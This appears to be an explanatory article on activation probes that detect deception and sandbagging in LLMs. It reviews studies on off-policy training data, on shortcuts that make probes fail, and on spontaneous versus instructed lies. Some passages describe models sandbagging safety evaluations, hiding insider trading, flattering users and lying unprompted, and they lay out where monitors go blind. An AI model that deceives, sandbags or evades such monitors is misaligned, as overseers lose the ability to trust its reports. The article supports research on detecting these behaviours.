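Some unwanted LLM behaviour is hard to see in the text, such as lying to the user or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). An activation probe is a small classifier that detects signs of such behaviour in the LLM's internal activations. It adds little computation because the LLM produces the activations anyway. Real examples of this behaviour are even scarcer than real harmful messages, so developers usually train probes on staged examples.

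### How a linear probe works

A linear probe takes the LLM's activations for one token at one layer, a vector h, and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The developer chooses a layer and runs the LLM on examples labeled "deceptive" (y = 1) or "honest" (y = 0). Logistic regression then finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

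The LLM itself doesn't change. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. To score a whole answer, developers often average over its tokens or use only the last one.

On-policy data are texts that the monitored LLM produced on its own in the relevant situation, such as a lie nobody asked for. Off-policy data are texts that came from another source or that the LLM wrote on instruction. Many researchers use "on-policy" more loosely, for anything the monitored LLM wrote. Developers can record activations for text from another source by prefilling, which means inserting the text as if it were the LLM's own answer.

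### Why developers stage the behaviour

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Such a label is a claim about what the LLM believes and is trying to achieve, and a transcript may not be enough to determine either.

LLMs trained to be honest assistants have rarely deceived by default, so researchers tell them to lie or put them in a fictional scenario that encourages lying. This makes it unclear whether the LLM is trying to mislead anyone or just playing a character. The prompt may even change what the LLM believes, in which case the LLM can contradict an earlier answer without lying.

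### High scores from simple training data

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used very simple training data in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe it in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, each training answer is a prefilled factual statement, such as one about the blue whale. It appears once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to predict which instruction preceded the statement. It skips the last five tokens so that it can't rely on whether the statement is true.

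Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on much richer scenarios, including some in which an LLM concealed insider trading or sandbagged on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. Training data can evidently be useful without resembling the behaviour the probe has to detect.

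They still did not think the probe worked well enough to be a robust defence, and it sometimes flagged completely honest answers. The 1% rate also applies to chat unrelated to deception, and could be much higher for honest answers in situations that encourage an LLM to lie.

Natarajan and colleagues used the same method on a smaller LLM, Gemma 2 9B, and tested the probe on ten datasets. AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The lowest score was on a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures LLMs to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore differed between honest and deceptive answers in those datasets, but the probe trained on simple facts often failed to detect this.

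### Instructions as a shortcut

A probe trained on staged lies may learn to detect the instruction to lie. Suppose two numbers describe each activation. The first rises by 1 when the LLM deceives, and the second rises by 3 when its prompt tells it to lie. Both vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. If every lie in the training data is instructed, logistic regression gives the second number three times the weight of the first.

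This probe has an AUROC of 0.99 on instructed lies but 0.59 on spontaneous ones. A probe trained on spontaneous lies would reach 0.76 on them. With a threshold halfway between the two training classes, the first probe flags 10% of spontaneous lies and 6% of honest answers, so it is nearly useless for the developer's purpose.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a lie. A probe that detects instructions would also be expected to produce this result, since the two training classes contain the same statements and differ only in the instruction. In one test, the prompt told the LLM to protect Boeing's reputation, even by leaving things out. The LLM answered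 a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically. They had three LLMs answer factual questions as ordinary assistants and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They count a false answer as a lie if it contradicts the LLM's answer as an ordinary assistant. This definition is debatable for role-play but gives clear labels.

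In the first test, each answer came after the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone revealed the label. In the second test, true and false answers both came after the character's prompt. A third test used questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer broke the instruction, as in "(13)", and the wrong one obeyed it, as in "[11]". The table gives AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

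| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after instructed lies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

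The first two rows are probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The last column shows that all four older probes tended to rate the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient correct one. For the probe in the first row, the training data may explain this. A true statement complies with an instruction to be honest but violates an instruction to be dishonest, so the probe can learn to treat disobedience as deception.

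The new probe learned from simple true and false statements about cities, translations and chemical symbols. A third of its data were yes-or-no questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. The data paired this instruction with both correct and incorrect answers, labelled only by factual accuracy. Treating obedience as a sign of truth would therefore give the wrong labels in these examples, which discourages the probe from doing so, much as random backgrounds stop a classifier from relying on scenery.

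All the answers in this training set were prefilled, so the most successful probe was trained entirely on off-policy data. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the data to remove that shortcut. The scores on the characters are better evidence, since no character appeared in training. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests for specific shortcuts, but only 0.171 with the characters' prompts.

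### Changing the writer and changing the subject

Off-policy text can introduce another shortcut if an LLM's activations show that it did not write the text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which text from another source replaced one of the assistant's turns. Some recent models could recognise the replacement when asked, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned it without being asked.

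*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that an LLM detects a prefilled answer by comparing the text with what it was about to say, which its activations already represent while it reads the question. When the researchers replaced those activations with ones that matched the prefilled text, the LLM stopped reporting the prefill. If all the deceptive training examples are prefilled and the LLM wrote the honest ones itself, a probe could predict the label from the mismatch between the activations and the text.

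The generating model's writing habits also affect the training data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used GPT-4o to write its training conversations, and simple prompts produced examples that relied too heavily on particular words to show whether the stakes were high.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, varied the writer and the subject separately. Their main dataset, DolusChat, pairs truthful and deceptive replies to the same prompt, written by people or by leading LLMs. In a second version, the monitored LLM wrote both replies and was usually instructed to deceive when writing the deceptive one. They call this version on-policy but acknowledge that it isn't strictly so.

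Probes worked well when the training and test replies came from the same kind of writer. When trained and tested on DolusChat's original replies, with a threshold that caught 90% of lies, they flagged under 3% of truthful replies for every LLM above 1 billion parameters. Probes trained on the original replies did much worse on text written by the monitored LLM, flagging more than half of Llama 8B's truthful replies at high recall. For Llama 70B, probes trained on the LLM's own text also raised many false alarms on the original replies. Using the same kind of writer for training and test replies therefore mattered more than training on the monitored LLM's text.

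Changing the subject also increased false alarms. When the researchers trained probes on MASK and used them on DolusChat, the probes for Qwen models flagged more than 30% of truthful replies at 90% recall. Llama probes transferred better, but those for Llama 8B still flagged about 50% of truthful replies at 99% recall. These figures don't show which change does more harm, because MASK also differs from DolusChat in size and format.

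### Lies that nobody asked for

In the second version of DolusChat, the monitored LLM sometimes deceived without any instruction. These cases made up 9% of the deceptive test replies for Llama 8B and 4% for Llama 70B. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked how often the probe gave the deceptive reply a higher score than the truthful reply to the same prompt, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Training replies | Llama 8B, spontaneous lies | Llama 70B, spontaneous lies |
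|---|---|---|
| Written by others | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Written by the monitored LLM | 0.61 | 0.72 |

The figures for instructed lies were between 0.90 and 1.00. At the threshold the researchers would use in practice, the probe flagged only 9% of Llama 8B's spontaneous lies and 2% of Llama 70B's.

The overall AUROC of 0.98 for Llama 70B hides this failure. If 4% of the lies are spontaneous, a probe that ranks every instructed lie correctly and guesses randomly on the spontaneous ones also scores 0.98. Training on the monitored LLM's own text helped somewhat, but most of the lies in that text were still instructed.

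The missed lies were subtle, so Hollinsworth and colleagues do not treat the result as strong evidence that the probe is broken. One reply labeled deceptive disclosed a security failure in nearly the same words as the truthful reply, and a low score on such a pair may reflect a doubtful label.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found better transfer in Llama 3.1 70B. Luikham tested probes on spontaneous lies, which the model told in scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. The best probe trained on instructed lies detected them with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The honest and deceptive answers could come from different scenarios, so the probes may partly have detected scenarios that encourage lying rather than the lies themselves. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided this problem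 by comparing two replies to the same prompt.

Probes trained on instructed lies did much worse when they also had to distinguish fabrication from omission, correctly classifying only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous lies, however, recognised instructed ones almost perfectly. Instructed lies are therefore an easy test, and a high score on them is weak evidence that a probe can detect spontaneous ones.

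### On-policy lies did not fix generalisation

If probes fail on new kinds of deception because their training text is off-policy, training them with on-policy lies should help. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study with Anthropic, tested this idea with lies that open LLMs told in 12 settings, including sandbagging at chess, agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, and giving a false explanation for an answer. Most settings put the LLMs under pressure to deceive, but only some prompts told them to lie. The researchers collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families.

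Their detectors were Gemma 3 models fine-tuned to answer whether they had lied, not activation probes. Half of the lie types were used for training and the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets did not help. A much larger LLM, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked.

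How well a detector transferred depended on how similar the settings looked. A detector trained on cases where the LLM denied being able to read ASCII art also worked on chess sandbagging, where the LLM also claims to be less capable than it is. Detectors trained on other kinds of lies almost never recognised sandbagging. As with the malicious prompts in held-out datasets, high accuracy on the training sources did not carry over to new ones.

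The study therefore suggests that off-policy text is not the only cause of poor generalisation. Hopkins and colleagues did not train a comparable detector on off-policy lies alone, so on-policy text may still have helped. In several settings, the truthful and deceptive examples had different prompts, so a detector could learn to recognise the prompt. The labels were also uncertain, and a check by GPT-5 changed about 25% of them. Text from the monitored LLM can still be unfaithful in its labels or in the situation that produced it.

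### When ten examples beat 626

A small experiment with Qwen2.5 7B shows how much the details of off-policy data can matter. The prompt told the LLM to answer trivia questions and add "I HATE YOU" if the question contained a trigger phrase. In the on-policy positive examples, the LLM followed this instruction. In the off-policy ones, the questions had no trigger, and "I HATE YOU" was pasted onto the end of the LLM's ordinary answers.

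In one condition, the probe read only the first five tokens of each answer. A probe trained on five positive and five negative on-policy examples did better than one trained on 626 examples. The larger set also included five on-policy positives, but its other 308 positives were off-policy.

The way the off-policy examples were built probably explains this result. An LLM's activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token. Before the pasted phrase, an off-policy positive is an ordinary answer, so 308 of the labels were effectively wrong. The on-policy positives all had the trigger in the question, which the probe could detect without learning anything about hostility. When the probe was given whole answers, including the pasted phrase, the off-policy examples alone were enough for perfect scores.

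### Checking faithfulness in activation space

A developer can compare staged and real deception by calculating a direction for each. Let d be the difference in average activations between deceptive and honest answers, as in activation steering, with the same LLM, layer and token positions for both datasets. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is

cos = (d_staged · d_real) / (‖d_staged‖ ‖d_real‖),

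which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Luikham compared instructed with spontaneous lies in this way. Over the tokens of the answer, the cosine was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. At the last token of the prompt, it was only 0.05 and 0.01, so the similarity depends heavily on where the developer measures it.

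Sampling noise also lowers the cosine. Suppose the activations have 8,192 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, and deception moves the average by a distance of 10. With unlimited staged examples but only 20 real lies and 20 real honest answers, the expected cosine is about 0.33 even if the true directions are identical. To see how much of a gap is due to sample size, the developer can repeatedly draw equally small samples from the staged data and compare the direction from each with the direction from the remaining staged data.

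Cosine similarity can't replace a transfer test. Luikham's probe trained on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 98% on instructed lies, even though the cosine similarity was only about 0.5. The developer should also train a probe on the staged data and test it on the real examples, ideally with honest and deceptive answers to the same prompt.

A real-versus-synthetic detector can also use activations. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) sets up a related task, in which a detector uses an LLM's activations to classify a text as written by that LLM or by a person. A developer can run this check on only the honest answers in a probe's training data, so that deception can't explain the difference. If the detector succeeds, the honest and deceptive classes need the same mix of human and LLM writers.

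The developer should then test the probe on examples where features that usually accompany deception appear without it, such as honest answers after an instruction to lie, harmless answers that break a formatting rule, and openly fictional stories. A probe that flags these has probably learned something other than deception.

Even then, the comparison is reliable only if the examples labeled "real" are labeled correctly. Smith and colleagues recommend rerunning a scenario with small changes to find out why an LLM behaved as it did. For example, if an LLM hides a fact from a user, the researcher can state in the prompt that the user already knows it. If the LLM still hides the fact, its first answer may have been a reflex, which would make it a doubtful example of planned deception.
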